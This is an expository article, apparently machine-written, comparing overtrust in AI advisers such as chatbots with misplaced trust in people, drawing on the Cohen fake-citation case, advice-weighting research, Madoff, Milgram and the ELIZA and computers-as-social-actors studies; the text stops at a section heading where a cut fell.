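# Overtrust in AI advisers compared with misplaced trust in people

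## What it means to trust an adviser too much

Overtrust means trusting an adviser more than the adviser's reliability on the matter warrants. The adviser may be a person, such as a doctor, a broker or a senior colleague, or a machine. Psychologists have studied for decades how people take advice from one another, and engineers have long studied how pilots and factory operators trust their automation. Both lines of research are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models (LLMs), which are trained to produce text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about whether trusting an AI too much is the same mistake as trusting a person too much or a new kind of mistake.

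A New York court case contains examples of misplaced trust in both an AI adviser and a person. In November 2023 Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer who had once worked for Donald Trump, wanted a federal court to end his supervised release early. His lawyer, David Schwartz, needed earlier cases in which courts had done so. Cohen got some from Google Bard, a chatbot, and emailed them to Schwartz with summaries. Schwartz put three of them into the motion, but none of the three existed. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Furman (2024) accepted both men's explanations. Cohen had thought Bard was a "super-charged search engine". Schwartz had assumed that the cases came from E. Danya Perry, a well-regarded trial lawyer who had commented on an earlier draft, so he did not look them up. He told the court that he would have researched them if he had known they came from Cohen.

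Schwartz and Cohen seem to have made the same mistake in some ways. Neither checked the cases, and each relied on a good record. Perry (2023) explained in a letter to the court that Bard had given Cohen accurate information on other subjects. But the two men were wrong about different things. Schwartz was right about Perry, who later spotted the fakes, but wrong about where the cases had come from. Cohen knew they had come from Bard but misunderstood what Bard was. Schwartz also had a professional duty to verify the citations, while Cohen had no access to a legal database and counted on Schwartz to check them. One episode is not enough to separate the effects of these differences. A proper comparison needs definitions and measures, and some of the usual measures are misleading.

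### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech "trust" covers both a feeling about an adviser and the act of taking the advice. Psychologists keep the two apart. Trust is an attitude: the expectation that an adviser will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose if the advice is bad. Reliance is a behaviour: acting on the advice, whatever one feels about the adviser. (Some philosophers draw the line elsewhere, and doubt that a machine can be an object of trust at all.)

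The psychological distinction between trusting a system and using it owes much to *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and in machines. Another widely used definition makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to someone. Lee and See treat that willingness as an intention, and trust as the attitude that comes before it. In their account, people's beliefs about a system shape their attitude to it, the attitude shapes what they intend to do, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may lack the time to switch it on, or may find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. People also sometimes have to use a system that they do not much trust.

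A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what people did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice when they should. One reason is that a person may give a high rating to a system that merely agrees with them.

Behaviour is also an ambiguous sign of trust. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified what users wrote next after 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something to check. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases. The other 71% do not necessarily show trust, because some of those users may have looked the matter up elsewhere, which the logs do not record. Biswas and Lin also did not establish which answers were right, so nobody can tell from these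 figures whether users checked too little.

Overtrust and undertrust are both defined relative to the adviser's actual reliability. Calibration is the match between how far people trust or rely on an adviser and how often it is right. Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and undertrust, which they call "distrust", below it. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of undertrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

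Trust also has to be calibrated to each task. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes among the things a system does. Cohen seems not to have made such distinctions with Bard. His trust may have been reasonable for the everyday questions on which Bard had been useful to him, but he carried it over to case law, where it was far too high.

### How much weight advice deserves

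When advice takes the form of a number, researchers can measure reliance quite exactly. A participant makes a first estimate alone, say of the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate, then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that the participant closes:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 130 has moved 30 out of a possible 100, which gives a weight of 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it outright gives 1. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined. A weight of 0.3 is not unusual. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* reports an average of 0.37 for advisers whom experimenters described in neutral terms.

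Whether 0.3 is too little depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out the best weight for a simple case. Both estimates scatter around the true value without leaning to either side, and the person's errors have nothing to do with the adviser's. The scatter of each is its variance, the square of its standard deviation. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the final estimate has this variance:

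(1 − w)² × own variance + w² × adviser's variance

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight at which the variance is smallest:

best w = own variance / (own variance + adviser's variance)

Whether a person gives advice too much weight depends on how accurate the person and the adviser each are. Suppose the person's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 and the adviser's have one of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the advice is 400/500, or 0.8. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of about 8.9, a little better than the adviser alone. A person who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 undertrusts it, and the standard deviation rises to about 14.3. That weight would be right if the adviser's variance were more than twice the person's, but it is a quarter of it. Adopting the advice outright is strictly overtrust, since 1 is more than 0.8, but it loses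 much less accuracy, because the standard deviation is then 10. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the best weight would fall to 0.2, and 0.3 would be slightly too much.

The best weight depends heavily on the assumptions. If the person and the adviser tend to make the same errors, perhaps because they learned from the same sources, the best weight shifts towards the more accurate of the two. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors is enough to raise the best weight on the advice to exactly 1, so the person is right to adopt it in full. If the advice is biased, as a seller's valuation may be, it deserves less weight than the formula gives it.

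People also seldom know the variances and have to guess. Bednarik and Schultze examined what happens when people guess badly. If someone overrates their own relative accuracy threefold, weighting the two estimates by those guesses does worse than a plain average when the person and the adviser are about equally accurate, and worse than taking the adviser's figure when the adviser is much better.

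### Why accepted errors are a poor measure

When a question calls for a choice rather than a number, a common way to measure over-reliance is to count how often people accept wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found some version of this count in 13 of their 22 studies. This intuitive measure can nevertheless classify the best available strategy as over-reliance.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, a person working alone is right 60% of the time and an adviser 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 54 and both wrong on 4. They will disagree on the remaining 42, and the adviser will be right on 36 of those and the person on 6. The person's final accuracy depends on how they handle these disagreements.

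| What the person does when the two disagree | Correct answers out of 100 | Right answers given up for wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 60 | 0 |
| Follows the adviser half the time, at random | 75 | 3 |
| Always follows the adviser | 90 | 6 |
| Follows the adviser only when the adviser is right | 96 | 0 |

Only someone who can tell good advice from bad can achieve the result in the last row. Anyone else does best to follow the adviser every time, which means accepting all of its errors. By the usual count, this is the worst possible over-reliance. Someone who follows the advice at random half the time accepts about half as many errors, and so counts as half as over-reliant, but gets 15 more questions wrong.

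*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces a contradiction in published research to this source. People who decide with an AI's help often do worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet under the usual definition, most of the loss in the same experiments seems to come from following it too much.

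Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from their own. A person over-relies when this probability is higher than it would be for an ideal decision-maker with the same information. In the example, an ideal decision-maker who cannot tell good advice from bad follows the adviser in all 42 disagreements, so over-reliance is impossible. If the ideal decision-maker can tell, they follow the adviser in only 36, so a person who follows it every time is over-relying.

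Following the adviser at the right rate is not enough, either. A person who follows the adviser in 36 of the 42 disagreements but picks them at random gets about 86 answers right, compared with 90 for someone who always follows. Guo and colleagues call the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad a discrimination loss, and they distinguish it from the loss from following too often or too seldom. The remedies differ, since someone who misjudges an adviser's overall accuracy may only need to learn the figure, while someone who cannot pick out the bad advice needs more time or a stronger reason to examine it.

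Researchers disagree about what counts as over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) confines it to cases in which a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. It draws no conclusions about reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. The older scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe also counts people who were already wrong and stayed wrong after an AI agreed with them. In the example, the same behaviour yields ten cases of over-reliance under the older scheme and six under the narrower one.

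So a count of the errors a person accepted is evidence of overtrust only if we also know what that person could have known or checked. Schwartz, for example, could have looked up the cases. Perry argued that even a quick read should have made him suspicious, since one of them combined a case number from 2021 with a ten-year sentence already served. Furman was less sure that a reader would have noticed, and pointed out that the government's lawyers had not. But he mainly blamed Schwartz, whose job was to check.

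### Two ways to compare human and machine advisers

In a label experiment, every participant receives identical advice, but the researcher tells some of them, chosen at random, that it comes from a person and tells the rest that it comes from a machine. Suppose that everyone starts with an estimate of 100 and sees the advice 200, and that those who believe the advice comes from a person end at 130 on average, while those who believe it comes from a machine end at 145. The first group has moved 0.3 of the way toward the advice and the second 0.45. Apart from chance, the label must explain this difference, because nothing else differed between the groups.

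Giving participants identical advice labeled as coming from a computer or a person isolates the effect of the label, but the result is narrow. It depends a good deal on the wording, since "a person" may suggest a stranger to one participant and an expert to another. Giving more weight to one source is also not necessarily an error. Participants do not know that the advice is identical, and someone who expects a computer to be better than a stranger at arithmetic has reason to give its advice more weight. Holding the advice constant also removes whatever real chatbots do differently from real people, such as producing a fluent reply to every objection.

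In a live comparison, real people and a real AI each give their own advice, and the researcher records whom participants follow. The last of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) was a live comparison. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer, and then answered again. They followed LLM advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

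The LLMs in the live comparison may simply have argued better than the people did, so the gap of 18 points does not necessarily reflect extra trust in machines. In another experiment by the same team, the AI always argued on the final question for a wrong answer, against a right one that the participant held with great confidence. It persuaded 42% of participants in conversation, but 17% when it only displayed a one-line hint naming the wrong answer. Much of an LLM's influence therefore comes from what it says in conversation.

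The two designs can therefore produce opposite results without contradicting each other. People might rate advice lower when it is labelled as a machine's and still follow chatbots more than they follow one another. The live comparison is the better guide to what happens when somebody consults a chatbot, since users meet the source and the argument together. Testing whether people treat a machine differently because it is a machine requires the label experiment, or a design that puts human and machine arguments under both labels.

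### Six views and three questions

There are six main views of how overtrust in AI compares with misplaced trust in people:

- Overtrust in AI is the old mistake with a new adviser, and whatever leads people to believe quacks and confident superiors leads them to believe chatbots too.
- People defer to machines because they are machines, and accept from a computer what they would have questioned in a person.
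- People more often trust machines too little, so that the greater loss lies in good advice they ignore.
- AI defeats the cues by which people judge one another, because a chatbot can sound knowledgeable and well-meaning whether or not its advice is any good.
- People can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because trust in the full sense is possible only towards someone who can honour or betray it.
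- The difference lies in scale and accountability, since one system can give the same bad advice to millions of people and does not answer for it as a doctor or a lawyer would.

These views disagree on three questions. The first is whether people notice when an adviser is unreliable, and whether they are slower to notice it in a machine than in a person. The second is whether people discount advice from someone with something to gain, and whether they are as suspicious of an AI whose maker has something to gain. The third is whether confiding in a machine opens people to its influence the way confiding in a person does.

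## How people have misplaced their trust in other people

People overtrust each other because a swindler wins them over, a superior gives them an order, or an adviser simply sounds sure. They also trust each other too little, which is the more common mistake in laboratory studies of advice. People given a stranger's estimate usually move their own well under halfway towards it, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate.

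### Fraud

The term "confidence man" comes from William Thompson, a thief who worked the streets of New York in 1849. According to the New-York Herald's *Arrest of the Confidence Man*, published that July, the genteel-looking Thompson would walk up to a stranger, chat for a while, and ask whether the stranger had enough confidence in him to lend him a watch until the next day. The stranger took him for an acquaintance he had failed to recognise and handed it over. Thomas McDonald lost a gold watch worth $110 this way in May. Thompson was arrested only because McDonald happened to pass him in the street nearly two months later.

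Thompson offered no evidence of his honesty. He relied on his manner, and probably on his victims' reluctance to ask the name of a man they seemed to know. The trick also needed a big city, because in a village McDonald would have known whether he had met Thompson before. The historian Karen Halttunen links such frauds to the anonymity of a fast-growing New York, where more wealth was also taking portable forms such as paper money.

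Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, defrauded people who had good reason to think they knew him. Until his arrest in December 2008, he ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing clients with money from newer ones. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of it fictitious, and the clients lost between $17 billion and $20 billion that they had paid in. Many had come to him through Jewish charities and country clubs in Palm Beach and on Long Island. Madoff sat on the board of Yeshiva University, which also lost money. He sometimes turned investors away, which made being his client seem a privilege and gave clients a reason not to annoy him with questions.

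Regulators call this affinity fraud, because the swindler uses the trust that members of a community already have in each other. A new client could point to friends who had received steady returns for years. But the friends had not checked either, and they all relied on statements that Madoff's staff had invented. Their errors were almost perfectly correlated, so each recommendation after the first added almost no evidence.

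The official checks failed too. In 2000, Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, began warning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator, that Madoff's returns were too smooth to be real. In 2009, the SEC's inspector general found that the agency's staff had never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

### Authority

The Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience in 1961 and 1962. Participants thought they were helping with a study of memory. Each acted as a "teacher" and was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged them to go on.

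Milgram's most famous result comes from a single version of the experiment, but he ran 23 versions in all. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going all the way to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% did so, and the rate varied enormously:

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else works the switch while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
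| Baseline: learner in the next room, experimenter present | 25 of 40 |
| Dingy office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can only be telephoned | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| An apparent fellow participant, with no authority, suggests the shocks | 4 of 20 |
| Two apparent fellow participants refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

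(The often-quoted figure of 65%, which *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* gives for the baseline, corresponds to 26 participants out of 40.)

Haslam and colleagues identified eight features that affected obedience in Milgram's experiments, including the experimenter's legitimacy, his physical distance and whether other people in the room refused. The prestige of the building was not among them. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the procedure essentially works only for a scientist from Yale. That seems too strong, since nearly half of the participants in Bridgeport obeyed. But obedience did collapse when a second authority or a couple of peers disagreed with the experimenter.

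It is less clear that the obedient participants had misplaced their trust. Many seem to have suspected that the shocks were harmless. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* draws on an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave milder shocks on average than those who had doubts. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews with participants from straight after the experiment. They found that most doubted anyone had been seriously harmed, according to the British Psychological Society.

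If participants went on because they assumed Yale would not let them kill anyone, they were right, and their trust in the experimenter was better placed than is usually thought. But this can't be the whole explanation. Participants had an obvious motive, minutes after the event, to say they had never believed in the shocks. Mercier, who thinks the headline figures are inflated, also points out that many participants were visibly distraught, which would be odd if they all thought the learner was safe.

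Recordings of Milgram's sessions raise a different doubt. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 tapes. None of the fully obedient participants followed the memory test's procedure from start to finish. They broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, most often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming. Participants who eventually refused had broken it in 30.6% of theirs. Kaposi and Sumeghy think the obedient participants were not carrying out a scientist's plan in good faith, and that the experimenter's silence about the violations worked as a form of coercion. If they are right, Milgram's results reflect pressure as well as deference to an expert.

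People still obey in experiments like Milgram's. Jerry Burger repeated part of the study in 2006 with lower voltages and found obedience "only slightly lower" than Milgram had, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 participants in Poland pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts, when their only job was to test the learner. Neither result shows how many people would now go to 450 volts.

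A 1966 hospital experiment is closer to ordinary advice, because the nurses in it had to decide whether an expert was right. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how Charles Hofling's team telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. The caller, a stranger to them, said he was a doctor and asked them to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules forbade orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug, which was really a placebo, before an observer stopped them. When Hofling's team described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse.

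About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Only the second group deferred to the doctor's judgement about the dose. The first group failed to check, much as David Schwartz failed to look up the cases he thought had come from a respected colleague. Nurses also told the researchers that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed if anyone refused, so some may have complied to avoid trouble.

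Rank and Jacobson got a very different result in 1977, when they telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium in the name of a real doctor at the hospital. The nurses knew the drug and were free to talk to colleagues. Only two prepared the dose, and Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine in Amsterdam, reports that the other 16 all tried to check the order. Rank and Jacobson changed the drug, the doctor and the access to colleagues at once, so nobody can say which change mattered most. Simply Psychology gives more weight to a 2020 simulation in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 emergency teams an incorrect drug order, and half followed it.

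Airlines learned from accidents that crew members can defer too much to their captain. In December 1978 the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and the flight engineer could see that fuel was running low and mentioned it, but neither insisted that he land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. US accident investigators blamed the captain for not watching the fuel or heeding his crew, and also criticised the other two for not making their concern clear.

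In response, airlines developed crew resource management, which trains junior crew to speak up and captains to invite and listen to objections. United introduced one of the first full programmes in 1981. It is hard to measure how many fatal accidents the training has prevented, because such accidents are very rare and so much else about flying has changed. But its design sensibly addresses what went wrong on Flight 173, where the crew had the information they needed but the captain's rank made it hard for them to use it.

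### Confidence and honesty

Most advisers have no rank or uniform, and people judge them partly by how sure they sound. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. It is reasonable as long as people who know more tend to sound more confident, but it also leads people to trust anyone who can sound confident without knowing anything.

Confident people can lose their advantage in credibility when their errors are exposed. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses in fictional court cases. Before any errors came to light, confident witnesses seemed more credible than hesitant ones. An error then did more damage to a witness who had been sure of the mistaken point than to one who had been unsure of it, and the hesitant witness could end up more credible. So people also consider whether confidence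 was justified, provided that they find out, which may happen within an hour in court but took years for Madoff's clients.

People are also poor at telling lies from truth by watching and listening. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which 24,483 participants judged whether other people were lying, without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They leaned towards belief, correctly judging 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

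The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that the tendency to believe others is useful. His truth-default theory (2014) holds that people believe what they hear unless something prompts suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. Most people are honest most of the time, so believing them is usually correct.

Some arithmetic shows how strong this argument is. Suppose 10 of every 100 statements are lies, and people judge them as accurately as the participants in Bond and DePaulo's studies. They would catch about 5 of the lies but wrongly doubt about 35 of the 90 true statements, so they would be right about 60 times. Someone who believed everything would be right 90 times. This gap is a little exaggerated, because people in these experiments know they are looking for lies and are probably more suspicious than usual, but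 it would still be large without that extra suspicion.

The argument weakens when believing a lie does great harm. On the same figures, believing everything is the worse policy if falling for a lie does more than about seven and a half times as much harm as doubting a truth. This will rarely be the case in everyday conversation, but it easily can be when someone is investing their life savings.

### Giving advice too little weight

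In many experiments, however, people give advice too little weight. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to estimate the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. He then showed them another student's estimate for each event and let them revise their own. They earned a bonus for accuracy and had no particular reason to think they knew more than their advisers, so it would have made sense to give the advice a weight of about 0.5. The average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students were below 0.5. Using the advice made them more accurate, but by less than it could have.

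Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the reasons behind someone else's. His results fit this, since students who knew more about a subject, and so had more reasons to recall, gave advice less weight. Students in general also gave advice less weight the further it was from their first guess. This is understandable, since a very different answer may be a bad one, but it means people are most likely to dismiss advice when they have most to learn from it.

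The same pattern appears across the field, though it is less extreme than early studies suggested. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) notes that an influential 2006 review put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 datasets and 17,296 people, puts the average at 0.39. The true figure may be lower, partly because studies that found low weights seem less likely to have been published. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

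People gave more weight to advisers whom the researchers had described more favourably. The weight was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. If the two estimates are unbiased and independent, 0.48 is the best weight for an adviser slightly less accurate than oneself, and 0.32 is the best weight for one whose variance is about twice one's own. So people seem to treat an expert roughly as an equal and a novice as not much worse. If the descriptions were accurate, many people probably undertrusted the experts, and some may also have overtrusted the novices.

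Whether people trust advice too much also depends on the difficulty of the question. *Sometimes we should ignore advice*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes research in which people answered trivia questions with help from other participants, who said how much they wanted their advice to count. People used the advice less than the advisers wanted on easy questions and more than they wanted on hard ones. Some advisers evidently knew they were guessing, and the people they advised did not allow for this enough.

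Participants may also give advice little weight because doing so is a sensible habit outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a chapter of a thesis on advice-taking, accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but points out that in the rest of their lives too much trust can be very harmful. Experiments give them little reason to guard against this. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) observes that the research typically treats advisers as passive, with no strategy of their own. In 111 of the 129 samples in the meta-analysis, participants dealt with the adviser through a computer, usually anonymously.

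This largely reconciles the experiments with the frauds. Participants in a typical advice study see a number from a stranger who has made no effort to win them over, whereas Madoff's clients met a respected man through their friends. An average weight of 0.39 measures how people treat an unknown adviser who only supplies an estimate, and it is little evidence of how they treat one who works at gaining their trust.

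### The case against gullibility

Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that the frauds give a false impression of human nature. He thinks people are hard to fool, and that when they misjudge whom to trust, they usually trust too little.

Mercier argues from evolution that communication can last only if it benefits listeners as well as speakers, on average. If listening had mostly led our ancestors into error, they would have evolved to stop listening. Humans accept far more information from one another than chimpanzees do, and Mercier infers that they must be good at checking it. They compare what they hear with what they already believe. If the two conflict, they can still change their minds if the argument is good or if they have reason to think that the speaker is both competent and on their side.

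Mercier supports this with evidence from determined attempts to persuade people. During the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours. By his account, only about two professed to have converted, and both recanted once they could safely go home. Tired or distracted people also seem to become harder to persuade, whereas one would expect them to become easier to persuade if belief were automatic and rejecting falsehoods took effort.

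He also argues that bad advisers contribute little to many popular errors. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting. Many of them had never heard of Galen, one of the ancient physicians whose authority historians often blame for centuries of bloodletting by European doctors. People apparently find it easy to believe that a sick body needs to get rid of something, and the ancient physicians provided a theory for that belief.

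To explain why people would err towards distrust, Mercier gives the example of a neighbour who asks to borrow a drill. You can easily picture losing the drill if you lend it, but if you refuse, you never see the favours the neighbour would have done you in return. People can more easily imagine the immediate loss they risk by trusting than the future benefits they miss by not trusting.

The weight people give to advice fits this view well. Mercier notes that people move only about a third of the way towards a stranger's estimate, but that when people can discuss their estimates, the one who knows more tends to have more influence. However, he admits he has no good explanation for the popularity of homeopathy in France. He also accepts that people now hear from far more strangers than their ancestors did, although he thinks this mainly leads them to reject true things.

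Mercier's theory explains harmless beliefs more easily than harmful ones. He says that people are careful mainly about beliefs they act on, not those they merely profess, such as most conspiracy theories. Madoff's investors acted on their belief by giving him a great deal of money. Yet they may not have been careless by Mercier's standards. Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, he was already rich, so he had no obvious need to steal, and his clients' friends had been receiving their money on time. Levine's theory leads to the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that none of this would have prompted suspicion. Mercier and Levine disagree about whether people check what they hear or believe it by default, but on either account a lie is likely to succeed if it is plausible and comes from someone who seems competent and seems to have no motive to lie.

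### What a new adviser can expect

If people treat a new adviser as they treat one another, they will start out cautious. They will probably give a weight of about a third to an adviser who has no reputation and only supplies an answer. The weight should be higher if the question is hard or a matter of opinion, and lower if the person knows the subject or the answer is far from what they expected.

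First impressions should then change quickly. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people quickly form a view of an adviser's reliability, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. A visible mistake should therefore badly damage an adviser's reputation, especially if the adviser was sure of the advice. Advisers whose mistakes stay hidden should keep their reputation and may even improve it, as Madoff did for years.

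Friendliness, confidence, impressive credentials and friends' recommendations are likely to raise trust, whether or not the advice is good. Flattery may too. Trust is likely to fall when people can see that the adviser has something to gain, or when another expert or a colleague disagrees. Disagreement seems to have an especially strong effect. Most of Milgram's participants stopped when two others refused to continue, and almost none of Rank and Jacobson's nurses prepared the overdose when they could consult colleagues.

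Societies have protected people from bad advisers mostly by giving someone else the job of checking or by making it easier to object. They have not relied on individuals to get better at spotting such advisers. Hospitals have pharmacists check prescriptions and require staff to read spoken orders back. Airlines train first officers to challenge captains. Advisers who mislead people can lose their professional licences or be taken to court. In Thompson's case, the New-York Herald urged his victims to go to the police court and identify him.

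These protections fail when the people checking an adviser trust the adviser too. Madoff's auditor, a tiny suburban firm, approved his accounts after barely examining them. In December 2009 the SEC tightened its rules, generally requiring investment advisers who control their clients' money to undergo surprise inspections by an independent accountant.

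## The view that overtrust in AI is the old mistake with a new adviser

According to the continuity view, people overtrust chatbots for the same reasons they overtrust quacks and confident superiors. People can seldom check an adviser's knowledge or motives, so they rely on outward signs. They take a fluent, confident answer as a sign of competence, and patience and interest in their problem as signs of goodwill. These signs affect people whatever their source, so a machine that displays them should win the same trust as a person would.

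The view is attractive mainly because it needs no new psychology. Chatbots learned from vast amounts of human writing, and their makers then trained them to be helpful and agreeable, so they produce many signs of competence and goodwill. The view predicts that people will trust a machine as much as a person if both show the same signs, but not that they trust machines and people equally on average. They would trust a warm doctor more than a terse program, and a warm chatbot more than a curt doctor.

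### ELIZA

The oldest evidence comes from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords, split the sentence around the highest-ranked one and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply, changing "my" to "your". If it found no keyword, it produced a stock phrase such as "please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

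Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because therapists can seem ignorant without losing credibility. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program, and so credited it with an understanding it did not have.

People's reactions to ELIZA alarmed Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he suggested storing people's conversations so he could read them, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists thought a more developed version could treat patients, which appalled him because he believed a therapist had to understand the patient.

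The secretary knew she was typing to a program, so mistaking it for a person cannot explain her behaviour. But her request for privacy is weak evidence that she trusted ELIZA's judgement. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, which has no judgement to trust. ELIZA also gave almost no advice. Weizenbaum's worry about advice was a prediction. He wrote in 1966 that an illusion of understanding might lead people to credit a program with sound judgement, and that "a certain danger lurks there."

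### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, turned such anecdotes into a programme of experiments called "computers are social actors". They repeated studies of how people treat one another, with a computer in place of one of the people.

Their best-known experiment concerned politeness. People give a kinder verdict to someone who asks "how did I do?" than to a third party who asks about that person. Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether a computer receives the same courtesy:

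1. Each of 30 participants worked through a task with a computer that communicated in text.
2. Each participant then answered questions about how well that computer had performed. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical computer and some on paper.
3. The researchers compared the three sets of ratings.

Participants who rated the computer on that same computer gave it higher and more uniform ratings than the other two groups. The most important comparison is with the group that used a second computer, because it rules out the possibility that people are simply more generous when they answer on a screen. A second experiment with 30 participants and talking computers gave the same result.

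Participants in this research generally denied that they would treat a computer socially. Nass and Moon concluded that they treated computers socially "mindlessly", meaning that a few features, such as the use of language and a role that people usually fill, triggered a social habit before they considered whether it made sense.

Two related experiments came closer to testing trust in advice than studies of politeness to computers do. In one, B. J. Fogg and Nass had a computer praise participants during a guessing game. The praise improved their opinion of the computer even when they knew it was unrelated to how well they had played. In the other, participants ranked objects by their usefulness for surviving in a desert and then saw a computer's ranking. Those who thought the computer was on their team rated its information more highly and moved their own rankings closer to its ranking. Flattery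 and team loyalty sway people in the same way when the flatterer or teammate is a person.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness study by Nass and his colleagues and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as they would a person. She suggests that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new.

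If she is right, people's social responses to chatbots should fade as chatbots become ordinary, and so should any overtrust that depends on those responses. But the result has two other possible explanations. The original effect may have been a fluke, since each group in the first experiment had only about ten people. Or a desktop computer may now seem too unlike a person to trigger the habit, in which case the result implies little about chatbots, which discuss the user's own problem at length and in fluent prose. Repeating the experiment with chatbots, on people who have used them for years, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

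Heyselaar's result is evidence against the idea that the habit is wholly automatic. If language alone triggered it, decades of familiarity with computers should have made no difference. Defenders of the continuity view can accept that people learn to disregard some signs in some machines, but they then have to explain why people would not learn to do the same with chatbots.

### Experiments that compare the source

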